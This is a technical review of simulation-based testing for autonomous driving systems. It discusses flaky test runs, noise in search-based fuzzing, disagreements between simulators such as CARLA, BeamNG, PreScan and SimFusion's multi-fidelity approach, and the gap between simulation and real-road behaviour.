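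The tester also needs to know whether any driver could have avoided the collision. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, and the child starts running at 3 m/s from 2 m beside its path when the vehicle is 7 m away. If the vehicle immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it reaches the child after one second, still moving at 4 m/s. Braking alone cannot prevent this collision, so the collision is poor evidence of a fault in the ADS. With a trigger distance of 9 m, immediate braking stops the vehicle in 8.3 m, and the scenario becomes a fair test of how quickly the ADS reacts.

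Constraints that a language model derives from a traffic law need a different check. A tester can apply them to recorded runs with known verdicts, such as one in which a car stops properly at a yellow light and one in which it drives through despite having room to stop. If both runs pass, the model has mistranslated the law, and the fuzzer would search for violations that its oracle cannot detect.

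## When the same scenario gives different results on repeated runs

Two runs of the same scenario can end differently even if the scenario and the ADS are unchanged. A fuzzer that runs each scenario only once treats the verdict from that run as a property of the scenario. Suppose the pedestrian in the earlier example sets off when the vehicle is 14 m away. The vehicle needs 13.3 m to stop from 10 m/s, so it passes the test with 70 cm to spare. If a camera image arrives two frames late, the vehicle travels another metre before it brakes and hits the pedestrian.

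### Intended and unintended variation

Some variation is deliberate. For example, a simulator may randomize when a pedestrian sets off, because real pedestrians vary too. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) calls this intentional non-determinism. A tester can usually control it by fixing the random seed. Unintentional non-determinism comes from bugs or from components such as the rendering engine, and it remains even when every seed is fixed.

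A seed may not control every random choice. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even with the same seed. They add that if one pedestrian walks onto the spot where another should appear, CARLA leaves the second one out, and it does not record how many it placed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, noticed that CARLA and BeamNG also add random noise to each camera frame.

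Unintended variation often starts with the order of calculations. A simulator runs many tasks in parallel, and the operating system decides their order, which matters because computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore list floating-point arithmetic as a possible cause of flaky scenarios. But in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out that rounding alone is repeatable. The same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding error every time, unless the order of calculations changes.

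Game engines can also make results vary with the computer's load. Many games set the length of each physics step to the duration of the last frame, to keep the picture smooth on any computer. A busy computer then calculates the same braking manoeuvre in fewer, longer steps and arrives at slightly different positions.

Late camera images are another source of variation between runs, because CARLA runs in asynchronous mode by default, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*. A slow client may even lose sensor data, according to CARLA's *Configuring the simulation*. Synchronous mode prevents both problems, but it does not control the order of messages inside the ADS.

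Autoware, for example, uses ROS 2, in which separate processes exchange messages. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) describes 20 runs of a 24-process reference system that imitates Autoware's message traffic but performs dummy calculations. In 12 of the 15 pairs of message handlers, the order differed by more than 10% between runs, and in three pairs the usual order reversed. With a scheduler that enforces a fixed order, all 20 runs matched. The reference system doesn't drive a vehicle, so the experiment cannot show how often a changed order changes the verdict.

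### How far repeated runs drift apart in CARLA

Chance and colleagues measured the simulator's own contribution by leaving out the ADS. They used CARLA 0.9.6 in synchronous mode with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes at a T-junction in six tests, and the researchers repeated each test 1,000 times. They also kept the processor and graphics card busy with other work, at loads of up to 95%. For each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of every road user's position across the runs. The largest values were:

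| Road users | Collision | All loads, whole run | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | none | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles | between the vehicles | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles, one pedestrian | none | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles, one pedestrian | vehicle and pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians | with or without | practically zero | practically zero |

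The researchers set a tolerance of 1 cm for differences in position between runs, so that a near miss in one run would not become a collision in another. CARLA stayed within it only at moderate load and before any collision. About five seconds after the vehicle hit the pedestrian, even the position of the other car, which was not involved, began to vary between runs. Ending a run when the ego vehicle crashes therefore doesn't prevent this variation if two other vehicles have collided earlier.

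The effect of load is a problem for fuzzing because the easiest way to test more scenarios is to run many simulators on one machine, which increases the load. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation but did not remove it.

Large deviations can also be rare. In a preliminary experiment, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation ($0.997^{100} \approx 0.74$).

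CARLA (2021) announced that collisions in version 0.9.12 were fully deterministic if the simulation was synchronous from the start, used a fixed time step and received its commands in batches. But in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) still got two different outcomes when they ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. An oracle that checks only for a collision would have given the same verdict each time, but a fitness score that covers the whole run would have varied.

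### Flaky scenarios with an ADS in the loop

Osikowicz and colleagues added an ADS, TransFuser++. They split the 25 long routes of a public CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each scenario ten times in CARLA 0.9.10.1. They counted eight kinds of violation: collisions with static objects, with pedestrians and with vehicles; leaving the lane; running red lights; running stop signs; blocking other vehicles; and exceeding the time limit.

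Two runs showed the "same behaviour" if they had the same number of violations of each requirement. 88 scenarios always produced the same behaviour. The other 40 (31.3%) were potentially flaky. Of these, 28 showed two behaviours, ten showed three, one showed four and one showed five.

Under this definition, a run with one collision and a run with two count as different, although both fail, so the share of scenarios whose verdict changed may be lower than 31.3%. Two runs with one vehicle collision each count as the same, even if the collisions happened at different junctions.

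In the scenario with four behaviours, the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop junction. In one run it crossed safely. In another, the two cars blocked each other and neither could continue. In a third, the ego vehicle tried to pass and hit the red car. In a fourth, it got stuck, held up more traffic, then drove on and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions led to different decisions.

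In the scenario with five behaviours, the results varied because CARLA's collision sensor was faulty. The ego vehicle drove consistently, passing through a street barrier in every run, but the sensor reported anything from zero to five collisions.

The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most between runs. Its standard deviation averaged 0.30 across the 40 scenarios, compared with 0.09 for exceeding the time limit and zero for collisions with pedestrians. This variation is inconvenient because most fuzzers look for vehicle collisions. However, the tests used an old version of CARLA. The option to make surrounding traffic repeat its decisions exactly arrived with version 0.9.11, according to CARLA's *What better way to round off the year than with the release* (2020).

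In MetaDrive, Osikowicz and colleagues ran 200 generated scenarios ten times each and found no variation, even in the vehicles' exact paths. They had to work around a bug by resetting the environment before every run. TransFuser++ does not run easily in MetaDrive, so they used a small neural network that comes with the simulator. The scenarios also contained no pedestrians or cyclists. MetaDrive can evidently repeat a run exactly, but the simulator, the ADS and the scenarios all changed at once in this comparison.

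The researchers attribute all the variation in CARLA to the simulator. They argue that TransFuser++ adds none because its weights are frozen and its randomness can be controlled while it drives. They did not test this, though they could have fed it the same recorded images ten times and compared the commands. Frozen weights do not guarantee identical commands, because a graphics processor may add the network's numbers in a different order each time. Amini and colleagues detected no such variation in the original TransFuser, which makes the argument plausible.

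Extending the argument to every newer ADS would be risky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which is about simplifying scenarios that fail only sometimes, includes a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. That model can take different actions when given the same instruction and starting position.

### What one run and ten runs can detect

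If a scenario fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a scenario fails in 30% of runs, ten runs have a $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$ chance of catching at least one failure. If it fails in 5% of runs, ten runs have only a 0.40 chance, and reaching a 0.95 chance takes 59 runs. Ten passes in a row are weaker evidence of a low failure rate than they seem, since a scenario that fails in 26% of runs would produce them about 5% of the time.

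The same arithmetic applies to confirming a failure. LawBreaker reran each violation at least three times. A failure with a probability of 0.3 has a 66% chance of recurring at least once in three reruns, but only a 2.7% chance of recurring in all three. A tester who keeps only failures that recur every time will discard nearly all of these. If an engineer tries to repair the fault and reruns the scenario once, the rerun has a 70% chance of passing even if the repair did nothing.

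### Flaky rates in five test setups

Amini and colleagues measured how often verdicts change between runs of the same test. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of five combinations of simulator, ADS and scenario type (100 for TransFuser, because it was slow) and ran each test ten times. They had already turned on synchronous mode and fixed the random seeds they could control.

They call a test hard flaky if its verdict changes between runs. Soft flakiness is the difference between a test's highest and lowest fitness scores, and the table counts tests in which it exceeded 5% of the largest difference in that setup. The ranges cover four requirements: staying in the lane, keeping clear of vehicles, keeping clear of static objects, and reaching the destination. The last setup tested only staying in the lane.

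| Setup | Minutes per run | Verdict changed | Score changed noticeably |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1.5 | 4–16% | 4–65% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 5.6 | 0–6% | 4–23% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 12 | 0–40% | 4–98% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 2 | 22–74% | 46–68% |
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1 | 1% | 13% |

The fewest verdicts changed between runs on the empty road, and far more changed with the same simulator and autopilot when there was other traffic. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot varied less than TransFuser because its conventional controller smooths out small errors from its neural networks, but they did not test this explanation.

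Two of the researchers also watched recordings of 40 flaky tests. Only one showed something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared and left the vehicle in the air. In 11 tests, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning round. In the remaining 28, every run looked like ordinary driving, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Discarding flaky tests as simulator errors would therefore throw away many plausible failures.

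Amini and colleagues measured the effect on a search by comparing random testing that ran each test once with random testing that ran each test ten times and kept the lowest score. With Pylot, the ten-run version found 66 tests in which the ego vehicle came too close to another vehicle, and the one-run version found 19. The difference is close to what the formula predicts for failures with a probability of about 0.3. But the ten-run version used 10,000 simulations, and the one-run version used 1,000. At the one-run rate, 10,000 different tests would have produced about 190 failures. Repetition is therefore a poor way to find more failing scenarios, although a tester needs it to learn how often each one fails.

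The figures for the other setups are harder to trust. With CARLA's autopilot, ten runs per test found 645 failures to keep clear of other vehicles and single runs found none, yet only 66 tests gave different verdicts across runs. The other 579 would have had to fail every time, in which case single runs would have found them too. BeamNG's 74% is doubtful for a similar reason. Single runs found 712 failures and ten runs found 744, so most of these tests should have failed consistently, but the paper counts all 744 as flaky.

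Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from the scenario's settings and the scores of a single run. The classifiers predict whether the score will change noticeably between runs, which is easier than predicting whether the verdict will change.

| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
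| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Precision is the share of flagged tests that were flaky, recall is the share of flaky tests that the classifier flagged, and the F1 score combines the two. The first row contains an error, because its precision and recall would give an F1 score of 0.91, not the one listed. Flaky tests were also so common that flagging every test would have scored at least 0.78 with CARLA's autopilot and 0.81 in BeamNG. The result for Pylot is more impressive because flaky tests appear to have been less common in the Pylot tests.

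Running a test twice and comparing the scores found 37% of the flaky tests with CARLA's autopilot, 44% with Pylot and 71% in BeamNG. Using a classifier on a single run did better, but each classifier works for only one combination of simulator and ADS. The 10,000 labelled runs for Pylot would take 39 days on a single machine, so the method is worthwhile only for a team that keeps testing the same setup.

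### Why the worst-looking run overstates the danger

Suppose that in each of 100 equally safe scenarios, the ego vehicle passes a pedestrian at an average distance of 2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m between runs. A fuzzer runs each scenario once and keeps the one with the smallest distance. If the distances are normally distributed, the smallest will be about 0.75 m on average. The fuzzer reports a near miss, but further runs of the same scenario will average 2 m.

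In general, if $X_i$ is the score of scenario $i$ on one run,

$$E\left[\min_i X_i\right] \le \min_i E[X_i]$$

The left side is the expected value of the score that the search reports, and the right side is the average score of the truly most dangerous scenario. The more scenarios a fuzzer tries, the more likely it is to pick an outlier that scored low by chance. A genetic algorithm then fills its next generation with variants of that outlier. Keeping the lowest of ten scores per scenario does not solve the problem, because the lowest score reflects a possible outcome rather than the usual one.

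In *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Klikovits and Arcaini (2021) found that repeated runs of the same scenario gave different results with Autonomoose, an ADS based on ROS. They simulated another car ignoring a stop sign, varied that car's starting position, and ran each setting 30 times. The smallest distance between the cars varied by up to several metres across runs of the same setting, and no setting led to a collision every time. When they used NSGA-II without correcting for noise, its reported scores were better than those of any other method. When they averaged 30 reruns of the scenarios it selected, the advantage almost always disappeared.

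Running every scenario five times corrects the scores, but at one to two minutes per run, it lengthens a search over 1,000 scenarios from 17–33 hours to 83–167 hours. Klikovits and Arcaini's faster method averages each new score with the scores of similar scenarios that the search has already run. With 500 simulations, averaging over 50 scenarios found more dangerous scenarios than running each one five times, judged by the reruns. The advantage disappeared with a larger population. Averaging over similar scenarios could also hide a failure confined to a narrow range, such as the Autoware collision that occurred only when an obstacle stood within a particular 66 cm.

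### What the remedies cost

Synchronous mode, a fixed time step and fixed random seeds require no additional runs, though the simulation slows down whenever the simulator has to wait for the ADS. Any fuzzer should use them, but Chance et al. and Amini et al. still found variation with synchronous mode on. With a fixed seed, the fuzzer also tests only one of the possible behaviours of the surrounding traffic, so a scenario can pass reliably with one seed and fail with another.

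Fixing the order of messages inside the ADS takes more engineering. *RSLCPP* (2026) presents a library that fixes the order for existing ROS 2 programs, usually without changes to their code. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that needs no changes to the programs and runs up to 2.6 times faster than synchronous parallel simulation. Exact repetition makes debugging much easier, but messages in a real vehicle may still arrive in varying order, so a tester who simulates only one order can miss failures that depend on another.

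Repeated runs cost the most. Suppose one scenario in six fails in 30% of its runs and the others never fail. A 12-hour budget of 720 one-minute runs then gives these expected results:

| Strategy | Scenarios tried | Failing scenarios found | Runs of each failing scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything once | 720 | 36 | 1 |
| Run everything ten times | 72 | 12 | 10 |
| Run once, then repeat each failure nine times | 497 | 25 | 10 |

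Repeating only the failures is usually the best compromise. The estimate of how often a scenario fails should then use only the nine repeats, because the fuzzer selected the scenario for failing the first time. Including that first run would raise the average estimate from 30% to 37%. Another option is to run the scenario in several simulators, as in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), but simulators can disagree for reasons other than flakiness.

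Reporting a failure probability instead of a verdict uses all of these runs, but a precise estimate needs many runs. Three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 11% to 60%, and 30 failures in 100 runs narrow the range to 22–40%. The CARLA runs that Foster and colleagues collected took about 13 minutes on average, so 100 of them would take nearly 22 hours.

Bulat and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed per scenario by estimating a curve across related scenarios. Two parked cars left a gap of between 0 and 3.64 m, and each ADS approached the gap three times at each of 12 widths. From these 36 runs, the researchers estimated that one ADS, TFv6, became more likely to drive through than to stop once the gap reached 2.82 m, with a 95% interval of 2.59 to 3.06 m. Three runs at a single width would have provided little evidence, but the fitted curve combines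 the runs from all 12. The estimate relies on the assumption that a wider gap never makes the ADS less likely to drive through.

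## When two simulators disagree about a failure

A scenario that fails in ten repeated runs in one simulator may pass in another. In the earlier example, a pedestrian sets off when the vehicle, travelling at 10 m/s, is 14 m away. In a simple simulator that gives the planner the pedestrian's exact position, the vehicle stops 70 cm short and the scenario passes. In a detailed simulator, the ADS must recognise the pedestrian in rendered images. If that takes another 0.2 seconds, the vehicle needs 15.3 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s. The disagreement can also go the other way. If recognition adds no delay but the simple simulator models the brakes as too weak, at 5 m/s² instead of the detailed simulator's 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 15 m and crashes only in the simple simulator.

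Testers usually treat one simulator as the reference. A missed failure is a scenario that passes in the other simulator but fails in the reference, and a spurious failure is the reverse. A missed failure leads a fuzzer to discard a dangerous scenario, while a spurious one leads it to fill its next generations with variants of a crash that the reference does not reproduce.

Defects in a simulator can hide real failures or produce spurious ones. Fu and colleagues found that CARLA ignored some collisions, so those failures were missed. *DriveFuzz* exposed a fault in which CARLA did not apply Autoware's steering commands, which produced a spurious failure. More often, simulators disagree because they model different things. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose. A simulator that is adequate for testing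 planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception.

### PreScan and Pro-SiVIC in 2020

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake. They kept the scene simple, with a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right and no buildings. They varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates.

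In each simulator, the researchers ran NSGA-II 40 times for 150 minutes, which gave 400 scenarios. All 400 were critical, meaning the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or the time-to-collision fell to 0.5 seconds or less. A critical scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi did not detect the pedestrian. The researchers then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Simulator used for the search | Violations found | Still violations in the other simulator | Other scenarios that became violations |
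|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 38 of 171 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 of 164 |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were no longer critical because the car and the pedestrian moved differently. In the other 45, the scenario was still critical, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

The two simulators' verdicts matched in 53% of the scenarios from PreScan and 94% of those from Pro-SiVIC. The agreement rate therefore depends on which scenarios the tester compares, and a search in one simulator picks scenarios that are extreme in that simulator.

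The two searches would also have led an engineer to different diagnoses. A decision tree trained on the PreScan results attributed most violations to car speeds above 68 km/h, while the tree for Pro-SiVIC pointed to the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only finding common to both was that PeVi failed in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

Time-to-collision was the least consistent of the three fitness scores. PeVi's sensor component calculates it, and the value is 4 seconds when the sensor detects nothing. When Borg and colleagues moved the Pro-SiVIC scenarios to PreScan, time-to-collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of them, while the distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area changed by at most 1 m in 87%. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend fitness scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor models.

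Some of the disagreement may come from the connection between the programs. PeVi lost about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, so the researchers ran each scenario 20 times in Pro-SiVIC and used the most frequent result. They had no real car to compare with, so they could not tell which simulator was right.

### Digital siblings

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tried to use such disagreements to filter out spurious failures. They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, on generated roads without traffic. Their "digital siblings" were BeamNG and Udacity, a simpler simulator that, unlike BeamNG, treats the car as rigid. The method has four steps:

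1. A search in each simulator generates roads on which the car comes close to leaving its lane or leaves it.
2. Each simulator also runs the roads that the other one's search produced.
3. For each simulator, the method sorts all the roads into a feature map, a grid with the number of turns on one axis and the sharpest curvature on the other. Each cell contains the share of its roads on which the car failed.
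4. It multiplies the two shares for each cell to get a combined failure probability.

For roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, one of the networks never failed in BeamNG but did in Udacity. The product of the two failure rates is zero, so the method reports no failure. For roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, the same network failed on every road in both simulators, so the product is 1.

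Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates discards information about which roads the car failed on. Suppose a cell contains ten roads and the car fails on five of them in each simulator. The product is 0.25 whether the car fails on the same five roads in both simulators or on a different five in each. Because both simulators ran every road, the method could instead use the fraction of roads on which the car failed in both, which would be 0.5 in the first case and zero in the second.

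Biagiola and colleagues checked the combined map against a third simulator, which models the Donkey Car, a real electric car at one-sixteenth scale. They trained each network once on ordinary simulator images and once on images that another network had made to look like photographs, which gave six cases. In four of the six, the combined map correlated better with the failures in the Donkey simulator than either sibling's map did. For the Dave-2 network trained on ordinary images, the combined map's correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG's map and 0.58 for Udacity's. In one case, the combined map did worse than both siblings' maps.

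The researchers also replaced the failure shares with the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane. In all six cases, BeamNG alone then correlated better with the failures in the Donkey simulator than the combination did. The siblings therefore mainly protect against choosing the worse simulator, which a tester usually can't identify in advance.

### One search in several simulators

Each of these two searches still follows failures that occur only in its own simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents MultiSim, which runs every new road in two simulators during a single search. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the car's largest distances from the centre of the lane in the two simulators, the genetic algorithm uses four scores:

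$$\left(e_1,\; e_2,\; |e_1 - e_2|,\; n\right)$$

The search tries to make the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ large and their difference small. It also tries to make the last score, $n$, large, which is the distance from earlier roads, so that it keeps trying new shapes. The car fails if it gets more than 2.2 m from the centre. A road with errors of 2.5 and 2.4 m does well on the first three scores, while one with errors of 3.0 and 0.4 m does badly on $e_2$ and the difference.

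As a side effect, the third score can keep harmless roads in the search. If the car stays near the centre in both simulators, the difference is also close to zero, and an algorithm that selects by dominance may keep the road because few others beat it on that score.

The experiment tested the lane-keeping systems DAVE-2, ViT and TCP in the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. ViT uses the same type of network as language models, and TCP also receives the planned path. After each search, the researchers reran a sample of the failures five times in the simulator it had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

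The averages don't show how much the results varied between pairs of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of DAVE-2's failures and 98% of ViT's were valid, but only 26% of TCP's. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figures were 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. To get the best results, a tester would have to know which pair suits a new system.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to single-simulator search, because the failures it found had to recur in ten runs, five in each of the two other simulators. A road that fails in 90% of runs has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row and a 35% chance of failing ten times. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best MultiSim pair. It also found many invalid ones, so MultiSim's advantage there was having fewer failures to sort out afterwards.

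### Errors that simulators share

MultiSim's evaluation treats a failure in all three simulators as a true defect in the driving system, which is justified only if the simulators make independent errors. Suppose each of two simulators produces a spurious failure on 10% of roads. Both will do so on only 1% of roads if their errors are independent, but on the same 10% if the errors come from a shared wrong assumption about tyre grip. In that case, comparing the simulators will not reveal that any of the failures are spurious.

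Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as rigid. The researchers also made the scene look alike in all three simulators, with an asphalt road across green grass in sunny weather. This was necessary to run the same test in all three, but agreement between them therefore gives no evidence about driving in rain, with worn lane markings or on hills.

Keeping only the failures that both simulators reproduce reduces spurious failures, but it can also remove real ones. According to Borg and colleagues, PreScan concentrates on mechanics and Pro-SiVIC on accurate sensor models. A tester who requires agreement would therefore discard a perception fault that appears only with the better sensor model.

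On one 70 m road with three curves, the car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in both other simulators. The researchers observed that Udacity's car could not steer as sharply as the others, but they did not trace the cause of individual disagreements. They also trained a classifier to predict disagreements. Most of the cases it predicted lay between groups of passing and failing roads, where a small difference in the car's path is enough to change the result.

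### Choosing a simulator for each scenario

MultiSim can use this classifier to skip scenarios on which the simulators will probably disagree. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use a similar prediction to save time. Their program, SimFusion, runs a scenario in a fast low-fidelity simulator if it expects a high-fidelity one to give the same verdict. Unlike a surrogate model, the classifier does not have to predict how the ADS will drive. SimFusion works as follows:

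1. It runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and labels each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. It trains a classifier on these pairs. From a scenario's settings, such as the ego speed and the trigger distance, the classifier estimates the probability $C(s)$ that the simulators agree on scenario $s$.
3. It sets a threshold, which was 0.8 in the experiments.
4. During the search, NSGA-II proposes scenarios. SimFusion runs a scenario in the low-fidelity simulator if $C(s) > 0.8$ and in the high-fidelity simulator otherwise.
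5. NSGA-II uses the resulting scores to create the next scenarios, whichever simulator they came from.
6. After the search, the high-fidelity simulator reruns the failures found in the low-fidelity one, and only those that recur count.

A pedestrian crossing with an estimated agreement of 0.9 would run in the fast simulator, while one with 0.7 would run in the slow simulator. Sorokin and colleagues chose the threshold with the Youden index, which gives equal weight to the classifier's accuracy on agreements and on disagreements. A tester who worries more about missed failures than about time could set the threshold higher.

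The experiments covered two driving systems, three traffic situations and four simulators in more than 27,000 runs. Autoware Mini, a compact Python version of Autoware, had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and react to a car cutting in. It ran in CARLA and in a simple simulator that gave it the exact positions of obstacles. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a highway in BeamNG and CommonRoad. The low-fidelity simulator was 1.8 times as fast as the high-fidelity one in the pedestrian test and four times as fast in the FrenetiX test.

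Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues describe an alternative, MFBO-Drive, in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. It uses Bayesian optimization to choose the next scenario and its fidelity level together.

### High agreement with few shared failures

Before the search, Sorokin and colleagues compared the simulators on 592 scenarios. They report 78.5% agreement for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but add in a footnote that the low-fidelity simulator detected only 11.3% of the high-fidelity failures for Autoware Mini and 25.4% for FrenetiX.

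These figures do not fit together as labelled. The footnote's rates for Autoware Mini imply about 62% agreement, and those for FrenetiX imply about 78.5%, so the names are probably the wrong way round in one of the two places. The 78.5% agreement therefore belongs with the 25.4%. For every 1,000 scenarios, the footnote's rates then give roughly these numbers:

| | High-fidelity pass | High-fidelity failure |
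|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity pass | 768 | 50 |
| Low-fidelity failure | 165 | 17 |

The simulators agree on $768 + 17 = 785$ scenarios, but the low-fidelity one catches only 17 of the 67 high-fidelity failures. A program that always reported "pass" would agree with the high-fidelity simulator on 933 scenarios and catch no failures. Average agreement looks good because most scenarios pass. The other pair of simulators has 62.3% agreement, and its low-fidelity simulator caught 11.3% of the failures. The program that always reports "pass" would reach 85% agreement there.

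A second contradiction is that the table contains more spurious failures than missed ones, while the main text describes missed failures as much more frequent. If the main text is right, the 50 and the 165 are swapped in the table, and the low-fidelity simulator caught only 9% of the failures. The evidence is thin, because only 1.7% of the scenarios, about ten, failed in both simulators. Under either reading, however, the low-fidelity simulator missed at least about three quarters of the failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting the frequency of each type of error separately, which would have made this miss rate visible.

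### Where SimFusion's gains come from

Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with searches in one simulator and with a surrogate-assisted search, which skips a high-fidelity run if a learned model is confident of the result. Each method ran six times per test, with the same time limit of 2.5 to 6 hours. The average numbers of failures confirmed in the high-fidelity simulator were:

| Test | Low-fidelity only | High-fidelity only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
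|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Autoware Mini, car cutting in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| FrenetiX, lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

SimFusion found, on average over the three tests, 2.1 times as many failures as the high-fidelity search and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate-assisted one. It used 3,085 high-fidelity runs during its searches, 31% fewer than the high-fidelity search's 4,500.

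SimFusion's lead over the surrogate-assisted search is uncertain for FrenetiX. Sorokin and colleagues describe all the differences as statistically significant, but the surrogate-assisted search found 47, 50 and 56 failures in three of its six runs, all above SimFusion's average. Across the 36 possible pairings of a SimFusion run with a surrogate-assisted run, SimFusion found more failures in 19 and fewer in 15.

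To test whether the classifier mattered, the researchers replaced it with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17% more failures than the random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. This implies that the random version found about 36 failures per search for FrenetiX, more than twice as many as the high-fidelity search. Most of the improvement over the high-fidelity search therefore came from using two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier with the gains.

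Speed does not explain that remaining gain in every test. In the test with the car cutting in, SimFusion ran slightly fewer scenarios than the high-fidelity search in the same time (305 against 320), but found more failures because 58% of its scenarios failed, compared with 40%. The low-fidelity scores may have steered the search towards dangerous scenarios even where the verdicts were unreliable, which would be worth testing directly.

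The paired runs also took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. When that time was divided among six searches, it raised the time per failure in the pedestrian test from 44 to 62 seconds. A team that ran only one search would need about 152 seconds per failure, compared with 142 for the high-fidelity search, which needs no preparation. SimFusion is therefore worthwhile mainly for a team that tests the same system repeatedly, provided that changes to the ADS do not make the classifier outdated.

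SimFusion also missed failures. When the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and ran them in the high-fidelity one, 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% failed for FrenetiX. Over its six searches in the pedestrian test, SimFusion ran about 1,000 scenarios only in the low-fidelity simulator. If nearly all of them passed, it missed around 200 failures while finding 1,481. Testers can accept these misses when looking for faults to repair, but they should not use a low-fidelity pass as evidence that the ADS handles a scenario safely.

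Sorokin and colleagues call the failures in their results "validated", which means that they occurred in CARLA or BeamNG, not on a real road. If CARLA failed to apply a steering command, as it did in the DriveFuzz experiments, and the vehicle crashed as a result, SimFusion would count the crash as a validated failure of the ADS.

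## Whether failures found in simulation occur on real vehicles

A driving system that fails a scenario in every simulator may still pass it on a real road, because the simulators may all be wrong in the same way. Some benchmark developers acknowledge this limit. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models on new CARLA routes but does not claim that the results transfer directly to real-world driving.

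When the reference is a real vehicle rather than a second simulator, Lambertenghi and colleagues call a missed failure, where the ADS passes in simulation but fails in reality, "false confidence", and a spurious failure, which occurs only in simulation, a "false alarm". False confidence is more dangerous, and it is also harder to notice because a fuzzer discards most of its passing runs.

### How a discrepancy reaches the verdict

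Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. The table gives examples.

| Component | What it includes | Possible discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | road, weather, light | the real road slopes slightly, the simulated one is flat |
| Other road users | their movements and reactions | a scripted pedestrian never steps back |
| Perception | what the sensors register | a real pedestrian reflects fewer laser points |
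| Localization | the vehicle's estimate of its own position | the simulator supplies the exact position |
| Actuation | steering, brakes, vehicle dynamics | the same command turns the real car less sharply |
| Computing platform | the computer that runs the ADS | commands take longer on the vehicle's own computer |

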